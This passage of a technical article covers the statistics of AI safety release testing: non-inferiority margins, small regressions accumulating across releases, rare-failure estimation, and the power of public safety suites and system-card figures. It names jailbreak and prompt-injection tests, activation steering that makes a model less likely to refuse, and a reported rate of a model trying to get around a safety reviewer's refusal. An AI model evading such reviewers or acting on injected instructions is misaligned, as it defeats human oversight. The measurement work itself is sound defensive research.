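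A team may want a wider margin because the new version is better in other ways. For drug trials, the FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has an important advantage, while the EMA doesn't accept advantages that are only assumed at the planning stage. The EMA's stricter rule suits model releases better, because nearly every new version is expected to improve at something.

### A one-point margin allows failures to double

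When a pass rate is close to 100%, a margin of a few percentage points can allow a large drop in the odds of passing. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, found this problem in medical trials. Among 112 trials with a success-or-failure outcome, the median margin was ten points. When the old treatment succeeded more than 80% of the time, most margins allowed the odds of success to fall by half or more. A fall from 99% to 98% also halves the odds, so a one-point margin for version A is about as loose.

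The team can instead set the margin as a share of the old failure rate:

| Largest acceptable increase in failures | Margin at 99% | Cases per version | Expected failures per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point | 1,225 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 4,897 | 49 |
| 25% | 0.25 points | about 19,600 | 196 |
| 10% | 0.1 points | about 122,000 | 1,224 |

A relative margin also stays meaningful as models improve. If a team keeps its one-point margin after the pass rate rises to 99.5%, the margin allows the failure rate to triple, from 0.5% to 1.5%.

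Gladstone and Vach also estimated how often a treatment that passes a non-inferiority trial is worse than the old one. They simulated 174 trials using each trial's actual margin and sample size, assuming that 69% of new treatments are worse. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. The 56% includes treatments that were only slightly worse, and it depends heavily on the assumed 69%. Still, a team shouldn't describe a version that passes with a loose margin as "at least as safe".

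### Sloppy tests favour release

A flawed procedure usually hides real changes, which leaves the researcher with nothing to report in a difference test but can produce a pass in a non-inferiority test. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme example of a trial that accidentally gives both groups the same mix of the two treatments, so the groups look alike and the new treatment very likely passes. Even if only 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. A test system that accidentally sends some of B's prompts to A would have a similar effect.

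Easy cases are a more likely problem for a safety suite. Suppose the old version, A, passes 99% of the 1,225 original cases and the new version, B, passes 98%. If the team adds another 1,225 cases that neither version fails, the true drop in pass rate shrinks from one point to half a point, and the chance of releasing B with a one-point margin rises from 5% to about 65%. A margin in points therefore means little unless the team also keeps the mix of cases constant.

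A grader that misses harmful responses has a similar effect. If it catches only 70% of them and never flags safe ones, the one-point fall appears to be only 0.7 points, and the team releases B about 18% of the time. The team could correct for this by reducing the margin to 0.7 points, if it knew the grader's error rates.

Medical researchers ask whether a trial has *assay sensitivity*, meaning that it could have detected a difference if one existed. The European Medicines Agency considers a third group that receives a placebo the best way to check, though giving patients a placebo is often unethical. A safety team can check its evaluation suite in a similar way by running it on a version known to be worse. That version should be only slightly worse, since almost any suite would detect a model that had lost most of its refusals.

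### Small losses that add up

If the team compares each version only with the one before it, the pass rate can fall a little with every release. Suppose each of twelve releases lowers it by 0.25 points. No single drop exceeds the one-point margin, but together they take the pass rate from 99% to 96%, which quadruples the failures. A larger suite doesn't help, because each drop is smaller than the margin. The first of these releases would pass a one-point test 55% of the time with 1,225 cases per version and 97% of the time with 5,000.

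Medical researchers use the term *biocreep* for losses that build up over a series of non-inferiority trials. Drug B proves non-inferior to drug A, then drug C to drug B, and C may end up much less effective than A. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and valves, because companies may test each generation only against the previous one. Software comparisons can have the same problem. In *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers compared each version with its predecessor across three updates. It flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, but it would have missed a loss that stayed just within the threshold at every update.

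The usual remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original trials of the reference drug. In the example, the fourth release would be one point below version A and would have only a 5% chance of passing a comparison with it.

A fixed reference has limits of its own:

- If a later version reaches 99.5%, comparison with A would still let its successor fall to almost 98%. The team can prevent this by also comparing each release with the best version so far.
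- Luck in the reference score carries over. If A happens to fail 17 of its 1,225 cases instead of 12, every later 98% version has about a 15% chance of passing instead of 5%.
- The reference can become outdated. People find new ways to misuse models, and A's stored responses don't cover prompts written later. The team needs to keep A available so that it can run new cases on it.

Zhang and colleagues also mention limiting the total loss over a series of releases. If the limit is one point over twelve releases, each release has a margin of 0.083 points, which would take about 176,000 cases per version for each release. Testing several versions together is more practical. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids biocreep by testing all lengths of a treatment in one trial, and a safety team could similarly test its past versions together on fresh cases from time to time.

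### Twelve releases

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of releases. If twelve new versions are all as safe as their predecessors and the team tests each one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The chance that at least one version falsely appears less safe is about 26%.

With a non-inferiority test, 46% is instead the chance that at least one of twelve versions passes when all of them are worse by the full margin. If all twelve are as safe as the version they are compared with, and the test has 80% power, the chance that they all pass is only 7%, and the team would wrongly withhold two or three on average.

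The team can limit the chance of any bad release over the year to 5% by dividing that 5% among the twelve tests in advance. Each comparison then needs about 2,400 cases per version instead of 1,225. The extra cases are worthwhile if one bad release would do lasting damage. Correcting for false alarms is usually less important, because the team can recheck a suspected regression on new cases.

### Any category can block, or every category must pass

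An overall pass rate can hide a serious fall in one harm category, so teams often test categories separately. A team might block a release if any category shows a statistically significant fall, or it might require every category to pass a non-inferiority test, and these two rules lead to different errors.

If a significant fall in any category blocks the release, a team that tests ten categories without correction will block an equally safe version 22% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, the team needs about 3,930 cases in each category, or 39,300 per version, to detect a fall in a category's pass rate from 99% to 98% with 80% power.

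If every category must pass a non-inferiority test, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. A version that is worse by the full margin in one category can pass every test only if it passes that one by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5% regardless of the number of categories. Statisticians call this procedure an *intersection-union test*. Its drawback is that it often rejects equally safe versions. With ten categories and 80% power in each, such a version passes every test only 11% of the time.

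The table compares the rules when each version is tested on 1,225 cases in each of ten independent categories. The regression in the last column is a fall in the pass rate to 98% in one category, with no change in the others.

| Rule | Withholds an equally safe version | Releases the version with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant fall blocks, no correction | 22% | 37% |
| Any significant fall blocks, Bonferroni correction | 2.5% | 76% |
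| Every category must pass a non-inferiority test | 89% | under 1% |

Under the last rule, the team needs about 2,650 cases per version in each category to have an 80% chance of releasing an equally safe version. An unnecessary Bonferroni correction would raise this to about 4,170.

Requiring a new version to pass in every category is unworkable when the categories are small. Zhang and colleagues tried this rule on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and set a tolerance of three points. In one experiment, they continued training the network on all ten digits, which raised its average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. They then built candidates by mixing the old and new versions, and none passed. With so few images, a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the old version on every digit to pass. A team with few cases in each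 category could apply the rule separately to the most dangerous harms and test the rest as one group.

### Tuning and testing on the same suite

Teams often keep one suite and rerun it after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document collection change. Such a suite can show whether old failures have returned, but its results are weak evidence about new prompts if the team also uses them to choose or improve the model.

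Testing many candidates makes a team more likely to release one that should have failed. If a team tries ten versions that all pass 98% of cases, and releases any that pass a one-point non-inferiority test, the chance that at least one passes the test is about 40%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search over 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Without a correction, the search led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulation treats the candidates' scores as independent, so the problem would be smaller for near-copies of one model. The team can also compare any number of candidates on one set of cases, choose one, and test it once on another set. That single test needs no correction.

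Fixing the cases that failed does more damage. Suppose version B fails 24 of 1,225 cases, and the team changes the system prompt until 12 of those cases pass. The pass rate rises to 99%, but if the change helps only with those prompts, users still receive harmful responses nearly 2% of the time. The suite is no longer a random sample of the prompts B might receive, and a stricter significance level can't correct for that.

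The team therefore needs separate cases for development and for the release test. Once developers have studied a failure from the release test, that case belongs in the development set, and a new one should replace it. If a version fails the release test and the team repairs it, Zhang and colleagues count the repaired version as a new attempt that needs new data, unless the team had planned for repeated tests. When both versions run on the same cases, each release needs 1,225 cases, so twelve releases a year with entirely new cases would take 14,700. Teams that can't write that many could replace part of the test set each time and keep developers from seeing the individual results.

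## Can fewer cases do the same work?

A team that knows exactly where a model is likely to fail can detect a fall in the pass rate from 99% to 98% with 79 cases per version instead of 2,316, but it won't learn about failures elsewhere from those cases. A team can also reduce the number of cases by stopping a test early, using finer scores than pass or fail, writing harder cases, or reusing results from earlier releases. Most of these methods depend on an assumption about how the new version will fail, which the team usually doesn't know.

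### Stopping early

A team might plan to run both versions on 1,562 shared cases, the number needed at 2% discordance, but check the results along the way and stop as soon as the difference is significant. Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the versions are equally safe and each check uses the 5% level, that chance is 14% with five evenly spaced checks, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) counts this kind of stopping as p-hacking.

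In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that lets evaluators check the results after every case. It tracks a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the results are if version B is worse by the planned amount than if the versions are equally safe. When both versions run on the same cases, only the discordant pairs change the ratio. If 2% of pairs are discordant, three in four of those are new failures when B is one percentage point worse, and one in two when the versions are equally safe. So each new failure multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each fixed failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.

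The team reports a regression if the ratio reaches 32, which is the 80% power divided by a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. It stops without reporting one if the ratio falls to about 0.2, which is the 20% chance of a miss divided by 97.5%. If B is one point worse, the test takes about 1,070 cases on average. If the versions are equally safe and share half of their failures, it takes about 1,200, because they disagree on only 1% of cases. Both averages are well below 1,562, but a single test can exceed that number, so the team still needs spare cases.

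Wald's test needs a planned stopping rule in both directions. An *anytime-valid* test lets the team stop whenever it likes, including when the budget runs out. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes the simplest version as Wald's test without the lower limit. It works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets each time that the next discordant pair will be a new failure. If the versions are equally safe, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $40 is at most one in 40, or 2.5%.

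*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) approximates the number of observations such a test needs as the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the log ratio per observation. For versions A and B, this is about 28 discordant pairs, or roughly 1,400 cases, if the team guessed the share of new failures correctly. But if the versions' failures are unrelated, about two in three discordant pairs are new failures, and the same bets require about 3,000 cases.

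Kotawala avoids guessing by spreading the bets over every share from 1% to 99%. On MMLU-Pro, this raised the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15. For versions A and B, the same factor would mean about 3,360 cases instead of 1,562. In simulations based on two pairs of models, the test stopped after 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as the fixed test needs. It found the difference 97% to 100% of the time, while the fixed test was designed to find it 80% of the time. A fixed test would need about 1.9 times as many cases to reach 97% power, so the higher power accounts for much of the increase.

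Kotawala also reports that a 1.88-point difference between one pair of models is significant in an ordinary test but doesn't reach the anytime-valid threshold. This seems to be a mistake. The models had 1,680 discordant questions in one direction and 1,454 in the other, and the paper's formula gives a ratio of about 79 for these counts, above the threshold of 20. The pair does narrowly miss Kotawala's stricter target, which also requires 80% power.

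The safest way to stop early is to stop once the remaining cases can't change the decision, because this leaves the error rates unchanged. In the previous section, a version passed a 98% threshold if it failed no more than 12 of 970 cases. Testing can therefore stop at the thirteenth failure, which a version that fails 3% of cases reaches after about 430 cases on average. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes a looser rule from 1982, *stochastic curtailment*, which stops the test once a significant result has become very likely even if there is no real difference. Stopping when that chance reaches 90% can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to at most 5.6%.

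If a suite runs one policy area after another, a test that stops early has covered only the first few areas, so the team should shuffle the cases first. Shuffling isn't enough when cases come from shared templates. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether models understand price charts, places one bet per independent group of related items, and a safety team could likewise place one bet per template. If the test stops when the evidence is at a high point, the observed difference also exaggerates the size of the regression.

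### Testing only the fragile cases

If the team knows which 5% of cases are the fragile ones described in the section on repeated runs, it can test only those. They fail on 20% of runs under version A and 40% under version B, so the measured pass rate falls by 20 points instead of one. The two-proportion formula then gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or 79 cases per version.

Finding the fragile cases takes far more work than running them. The team would need about 1,580 random cases to get 79 fragile ones, but ten runs of version A on each case would miss about 11% of the fragile ones. To make up for those misses, the team would screen about 1,770 cases with 17,700 runs, nearly four times the 4,632 runs of the ordinary comparison. The screening is worthwhile only if the team reuses the fragile cases for many releases. The team also has to run version A again for the comparison, because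 the screening runs were used to pick cases that A failed and would make A look worse than it is.

Wang warns against judging questions by noisy results. When a model's answers vary a lot between runs, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, and researchers can't reliably attribute the noise to the questions.

The larger risk is that the new version starts to fail on other cases. A suite of fragile cases will miss those failures, no matter how large it is.

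*Stratified sampling* keeps some cases from everywhere. The team divides the population of cases into groups, tests more cases from the groups where failures are common, and then weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the population. With *W* for that share and *S*² for the sum of the two versions' variances in the group, the best allocation tests each group in proportion to *W* × *S*. The number of cases per version is then

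*n* = 7.85 × ( sum of *W* × *S* over all groups )² / *δ*².

This helps much less once some failures come from outside the fragile group. Suppose the fragile 5% fail on 15% of runs under A and 35% under B, and the other 95% fail on about 0.26% of runs under both. The pass rates are again 99% and 98%. The formula gives 764 cases per version, 231 fragile and 533 ordinary. The saving drops from a factor of 29 to a factor of three, even though only a quarter of version A's failures come from ordinary cases. If B instead develops a new weakness in the ordinary cases that lowers the overall pass rate by one percentage point, this suite has about 46% power to detect it.

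The team also has to know how common fragile cases are. If 50 of 1,000 random cases are fragile, the 95% interval for their share runs from 3.7% to 6.5%, and the estimated overall failure rate is uncertain by the same proportion. This uncertainty affects the estimated failure rate more than the judgment of which version is worse, because both versions' scores use the same weights.

### Scores finer than pass or fail

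A pass/fail verdict treats a nearly harmful response the same as a firm refusal. A finer score can show that a model is getting closer to failing before it fails any cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses such scores because they remain informative when a test contains no failures.

Miller suggests using the model's probability of the correct answer as the score. In his example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this cuts the variance by two-thirds, as much as unlimited repeated runs could. For versions A and B with the fragile cases, it would reduce the number of shared cases needed from 1,719 to 150 if a single token decided whether the model refuses.

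Miller limits this method to tests where the model doesn't reason in text before answering. No single token determines whether a long response is harmful, and a model can open with a refusal and still give the harmful details later. The probability that a response is harmful is the sum of the probabilities of every possible harmful response, and there are far too many to list. An agent's results also depend on what its tools return, which the model's probabilities don't cover.

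Researchers sometimes use the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a substitute for the probability of any harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for outputs about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, because computing it takes only one pass through the model. They note that it misses the same instructions in different words.

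Another option is for the grader to rate how harmful each response is. Suppose these ratings follow a normal distribution, a response fails if its rating is above a fixed limit, and version B raises every rating by the same small amount compared with A. For the pass rate to fall from 99% to 98%, the average rating has to rise by 0.27 standard deviations. Comparing average ratings would detect that with about 212 cases per version instead of 2,316.

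The saving depends on the whole distribution of ratings shifting. If B gets worse on only 1% of cases, and their ratings rise by three standard deviations, the average rises by just 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting that would take more than 17,000 cases per version, far more than counting failures would take. The average can also rise for harmless reasons, such as B explaining its refusals in more detail. A team can use graded scores as an early warning, but it should still count failures separately.

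### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

A model that almost always refuses a request may still comply once in several thousand attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five small open models, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the prompts harmfully. Over 10,000 samples per prompt, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the prompts.

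*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero for a very rare output. *Importance sampling* instead draws responses from a different distribution that produces more failures, then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample from that version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

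For example, suppose the real model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one in every ten. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful responses. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the real model instead, they would contain no harmful responses 95% of the time.

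Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and reported similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The check is convincing for failure rates around 1% but weak for the rarest ones, because at a true rate of one in 10,000, the ordinary samples would contain only about one harmful response. The plots also leave out prompts for which the 10,000 samples contained no failure, and some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check this way. The method needs access to the model's weights and was tested only on single responses from models that don't reason before answering.

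Importance sampling can also fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how this happens when the unsafe version rarely produces some of the harmful responses that the real model can give. Those responses usually don't appear in the sample, so the estimate is too low. Occasionally one does appear, and its enormous weight makes the estimate far too high.

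Other methods do not use the unsafe version. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and move more of the sampling budget to partly written responses that seem likely to end in a failure. They use the model's internal representations to identify these responses.

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event could be six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a version of this on models with one to four layers. The rare event was a particular next token with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some of the earlier methods they compared often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and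 another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu point out that a previous evaluation adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a team wouldn't have in practice.

These methods reduce the number of runs needed per case. At best, they give each case's exact failure probability, as unlimited runs would. They don't reduce the variation between cases, which can be very large. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT prompt 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one prompt about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19%. Even a very precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting how the model will respond to a user who words the request differently.

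### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues try to predict how a model will behave on many more prompts than the developer tested. For each prompt in a small test, they estimate the probability *p* that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then apply −log(−log *p*) to the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory suggests that the results should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability among, say, 90,000 prompts.

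Researchers tested this method on four Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The researchers drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the test doesn't cover users who change their prompts after deployment.

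Angell and colleagues use their estimates to make similar forecasts, but their test was easier. They split the reworded prompts at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. The larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and a random split would put rewordings of almost every original prompt in both sets.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* later applied this kind of forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low on all eleven models. The paper proposes training models so that their worst scores are easier to predict.

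Even a good forecast is too rough for a release decision between versions A and B, because an estimate that is usually within a factor of ten can't show whether the failure rate has doubled. Forecasts are more useful for spotting dangers that a small test would miss.

### Harder cases

Many tests of AI agents have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and some have fewer than 100. Wang suggests that people accept such small tests because the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. One success on an important open problem would be convincing, but a model will probably fail such a problem, and a failure provides almost no information. Once models solve some of the tasks, comparing them takes as many tasks as it would on any other test. Wang concludes that small, hard tests would need to yield more information per task than whether the answer was right or wrong.

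If a team considers a failure unacceptable however rare it is, such as giving working instructions for a weapon, one confirmed failure is enough to block a release. If a test of n cases finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3/n (the rule of three), however hard the cases are, and that bound applies only to prompts of the same difficulty.

Unlike Wang's hard tasks, harder safety cases can make comparisons easier, because most safety suites produce too few failures. If version A fails 10% of a set of difficult prompts and B fails 20%, the team needs 197 cases per version instead of 2,316. This reduction requires that B also fails twice as often as A on the difficult prompts. If the pass rate on those prompts still differs by only one point, 90% for A and 89% for B, the team needs 14,749 cases per version.

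A harder test can reverse the ranking of two models. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first gave harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen 2.5 7B, but to more prompts after 1,000 samples per prompt. A team that relies on difficult prompts should therefore state that its result is for those prompts, and use past releases to check whether it predicts the failure rate on ordinary prompts.

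### Using results from earlier releases

Old results can safely reduce the number of new cases when they come from the old version, A. If the team has already run A on tens of thousands of cases, it knows A's pass rate almost exactly, and only the score of the new version, B, is noisy. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 99% to 98% then takes about 980 new cases, all for B. The old and new cases must come from the same population, and the same grader must judge both.

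Using old results as a prior for version B's failure rate, an option mentioned in the section on smoke tests, is much riskier. Suppose earlier versions failed 50 of 5,000 cases, and version B, which truly fails 2% of cases, fails 10 of 500. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how much weight the team gives the old results:

| Weight of each old case | Estimated failure rate of B | Probability that B fails more than 1.5% of cases |
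|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 2.2% | 86% |
| One-tenth of a new case | 1.5% | 47% |
| Same as a new case | 1.1% | under 1% |

With full weight, the prior hides a doubling of the failure rate, and B would need 5,000 cases of its own before its results counted as much as the old ones. A long record of safe releases makes this worse, because every release adds to the prior. Reducing the weight helps, but finding the right weight from the new results takes enough cases to make the prior unnecessary. Past updates are a better guide to how much weight the prior should get. If failure rates have often changed by half or more from one release to the next, the prior should be wide enough to allow for that, and it will then save few cases.

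## How large are published safety suites, and what changes can they detect?

The best-known public safety suites are too small to detect a fall from 99% to 98% reliably. Beyer and colleagues say the usual size is 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and list studies that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159. One reason for the small sizes is that some attacks need a lot of compute. GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful prompt, takes 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings. Developers' private suites seem to be larger, but readers often have to guess their size.

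### An audit of eight suites

Kaur calculated the power of eight suites to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. For each suite size, she simulated 8,000 comparisons with a one-sided *z*-test at the 5% level.

| Suite | What it tests | Cases | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless prompts | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | Response to harmful requests | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | Response to harmful requests | 520 | 22.6% |
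| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | Multiple-choice safety knowledge | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites has the about 3,679 prompts per version needed for 80% power. Half of them have enough when the failure rate starts at 8%, because detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes only about 430 prompts per version.

These percentages depend only on the size of each suite and on assumed failure rates, which Kaur took from sparse published estimates and applied to every suite. She considers her broad conclusions robust, but not the specific percentages. The suites also measure different things. A failure on XSTest is an unnecessary refusal, and a failure on SafetyBench is a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, so neither suite measures how often a model helps with harmful requests.

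Kaur also assumes that the prompts are independent and that each version gets a separate sample. But Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest as highly repetitive. If AdvBench had ten prompts per template, with a correlation of 0.1 within each template, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. In practice, both versions would also answer the same AdvBench prompts rather than separate samples.

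Kaur, the paper's only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, but readers can check her figures with the two-proportion formula. It gives 16%, 20%, 24% and 59% for the four suites. Her simulated figures are slightly lower for the small suites because the formula's normal approximation is poor when there are few failures.

### The same suites and a fall from 99% to 98%

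The next table shows the power of suites of these sizes to detect the fall from version A to version B, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The column for separate samples uses the *z*-test, and the columns for shared cases use the mid-p version of McNemar's test.

| Suite size | Separate samples | Shared cases, 2% discordance | Shared cases, 1% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (XSTest) | 13% | 13% | 11% |
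| 400 (HarmBench) | 19% | 25% | 37% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 25% | 34% | 59% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench subset) | 76% | 90% | over 99% |

Using the same cases for both runs helps the larger suites but not the smallest. At 1% discordance, a 250-case suite produces two or three new failures on average, and the test needs at least five to detect a fall. A 520-case suite produces about five on average, so the test detects the fall a little more than half the time. Of these suites, only the multiple-choice one would reliably detect a one-point fall.

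### An older comparison on two public suites

In the comparison described in the section on grading errors, Guan and colleagues reported that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused fewer harmless ones. To check whether the results on public suites were enough to support both claims, Beyer and colleagues applied a *z*-test for separate samples to each suite.

| Suite | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
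|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful prompts handled safely | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The claim holds only if both differences are real, and the XSTest difference isn't significant. The StrongREJECT difference also largely disappeared when people graded the responses. A new study would need about 820 prompts per model to detect the same four-point gap on XSTest with 80% power.

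The *z*-test may be too strict here, because both models answered the same prompts. o1 failed 18 XSTest prompts and Claude failed 28. The difference would be significant under the mid-p version of McNemar's test if they failed at least 11 of the same prompts, but not if they shared fewer failures. The published chart shows only totals, so readers cannot tell how many failures the models shared.

Beyer and colleagues emphasize that the original findings as a whole remain well supported, but only because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Those datasets aren't public, so outside readers can check only the smaller tests.

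### Working out a suite's size from its error bars

Developers have rarely published the counts needed to work out what change a suite can detect. In a preliminary review of nine documents by leading developers, from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to the Claude 4 system card of 2025, Kaur found only one rate of harmful responses reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents described the strength of the correlation between related cases.

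Readers can sometimes estimate a suite's size from its error bars. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.45% (± 0.46%) with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at greater length before it answers. Its table doesn't list the number of prompts. If the ± figure is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, each thinking mode had about 2,770 responses. If it is one standard error, each had about 720. The smallest detectable fall from 98.45% is 1.1 percentage points with separate samples of 2,770 responses and 2.4 points with separate samples of 720.

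The overall error bar is the size expected from about twice as many responses as each mode had, so Anthropic seems to have pooled the two modes as if they were independent. If it ran both modes on the same prompts, the error bar is too narrow. With a correlation of 0.5 between a prompt's two results, it should be about ± 0.36 instead of ± 0.29.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 95% intervals for a test of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. Astra refused 98.2% of attacks in the category for severe biological risks, with an interval from 96.8% to 99.5%. The table doesn't list the number of prompts, but the scores of two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, suggest there were 400 per category. All ten of their scores are multiples of 0.25% after rounding, as they would be with 400 prompts. Astra's intervals are also about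 as wide as expected for that number.

If a later model were tested on a separate set of 400 prompts, the smallest detectable fall from a 98.2% pass rate would be about 3.7 points, which would triple the failure rate. If it were tested on the same 400 prompts, a fall of 1.7 points could be detectable, but only if it also failed every prompt that Astra failed.

Comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test isn't informative about small changes. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the same category of attacks, but OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The suite therefore consists of prompts chosen for their success against older models, which makes those models look worse than they would on ordinary harmful requests, as OpenAI acknowledges. A second attacker, which OpenAI had not used in training, wrote half of the prompts, so Astra's high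 score doesn't come only from familiarity with the first attacker.

### Scores without a usable count

OpenAI also reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The description doesn't include the number of attempts. A score of 99.79% could come from 1 failure in 470 attempts, with a 95% interval for the failure rate of 0.005% to 1.2%, or from 21 failures in 10,000 attempts, with an interval of 0.13% to 0.32%. Detecting a doubling of the 0.21% failure rate would take about 11,200 independent cases per version.

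Astra scored 99.99% on a related test in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. That score requires at least about 6,700 attempts, but these may be repeated attacks on far fewer cases.

An external test by the company Gray Swan has a stated size of 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attack were an independent case, the smallest detectable rise from 8.5% would be about 2.8 percentage points. But the published rate is an average over behaviours, and several attacks can target the same behaviour, so that minimum is probably larger. The 18.5-point gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to detect either way.

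OpenAI describes several small regressions as "not statistically significant", including one for Astra on hateful image prompts and one for GPT-6 Luna on self-harm among users under 18. In the accompanying sentences, OpenAI names neither a statistical test nor the smallest change it could have detected. If those suites have 400 prompts per category, as the jailbreak test does, a comparison using separate samples would miss a fall from 99% to 95.9% one time in five. Anthropic similarly wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 across several areas of safety. That phrase doesn't specify how large a loss the tests ruled out.

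An earlier card's score may also be a poor baseline. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs. After OpenAI "slightly updated" the test in September 2026, the same model's rate was 7.3%. Some of that increase may be chance, but a team that compared a new model's score on the updated test with the old 5% could mistake a change in the test for a change in safety.

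### How many cases published differences would need

A reader who doesn't know a suite's size can still calculate how large it would have to be to detect a given difference. The table below gives these sizes for Anthropic's claude.ai rates from the first section and for several other published scores. *Section 8*, a second-hand summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives that model a rate of 97.84%, which is 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. The summary also mentions a new category on controlled substances, so the comparison is fair only if Opus 4.6 was tested on that category too.

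Two blog reviews describe other changes in scores near 100%. *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and calls this an important step back. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi notes that one of OpenAI's scores fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, and complains that OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the test measures.

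| Comparison | Scores | Cases per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 | 99.8% and 96.3% | about 240 |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 99.2% and 97.8% | about 1,150 |
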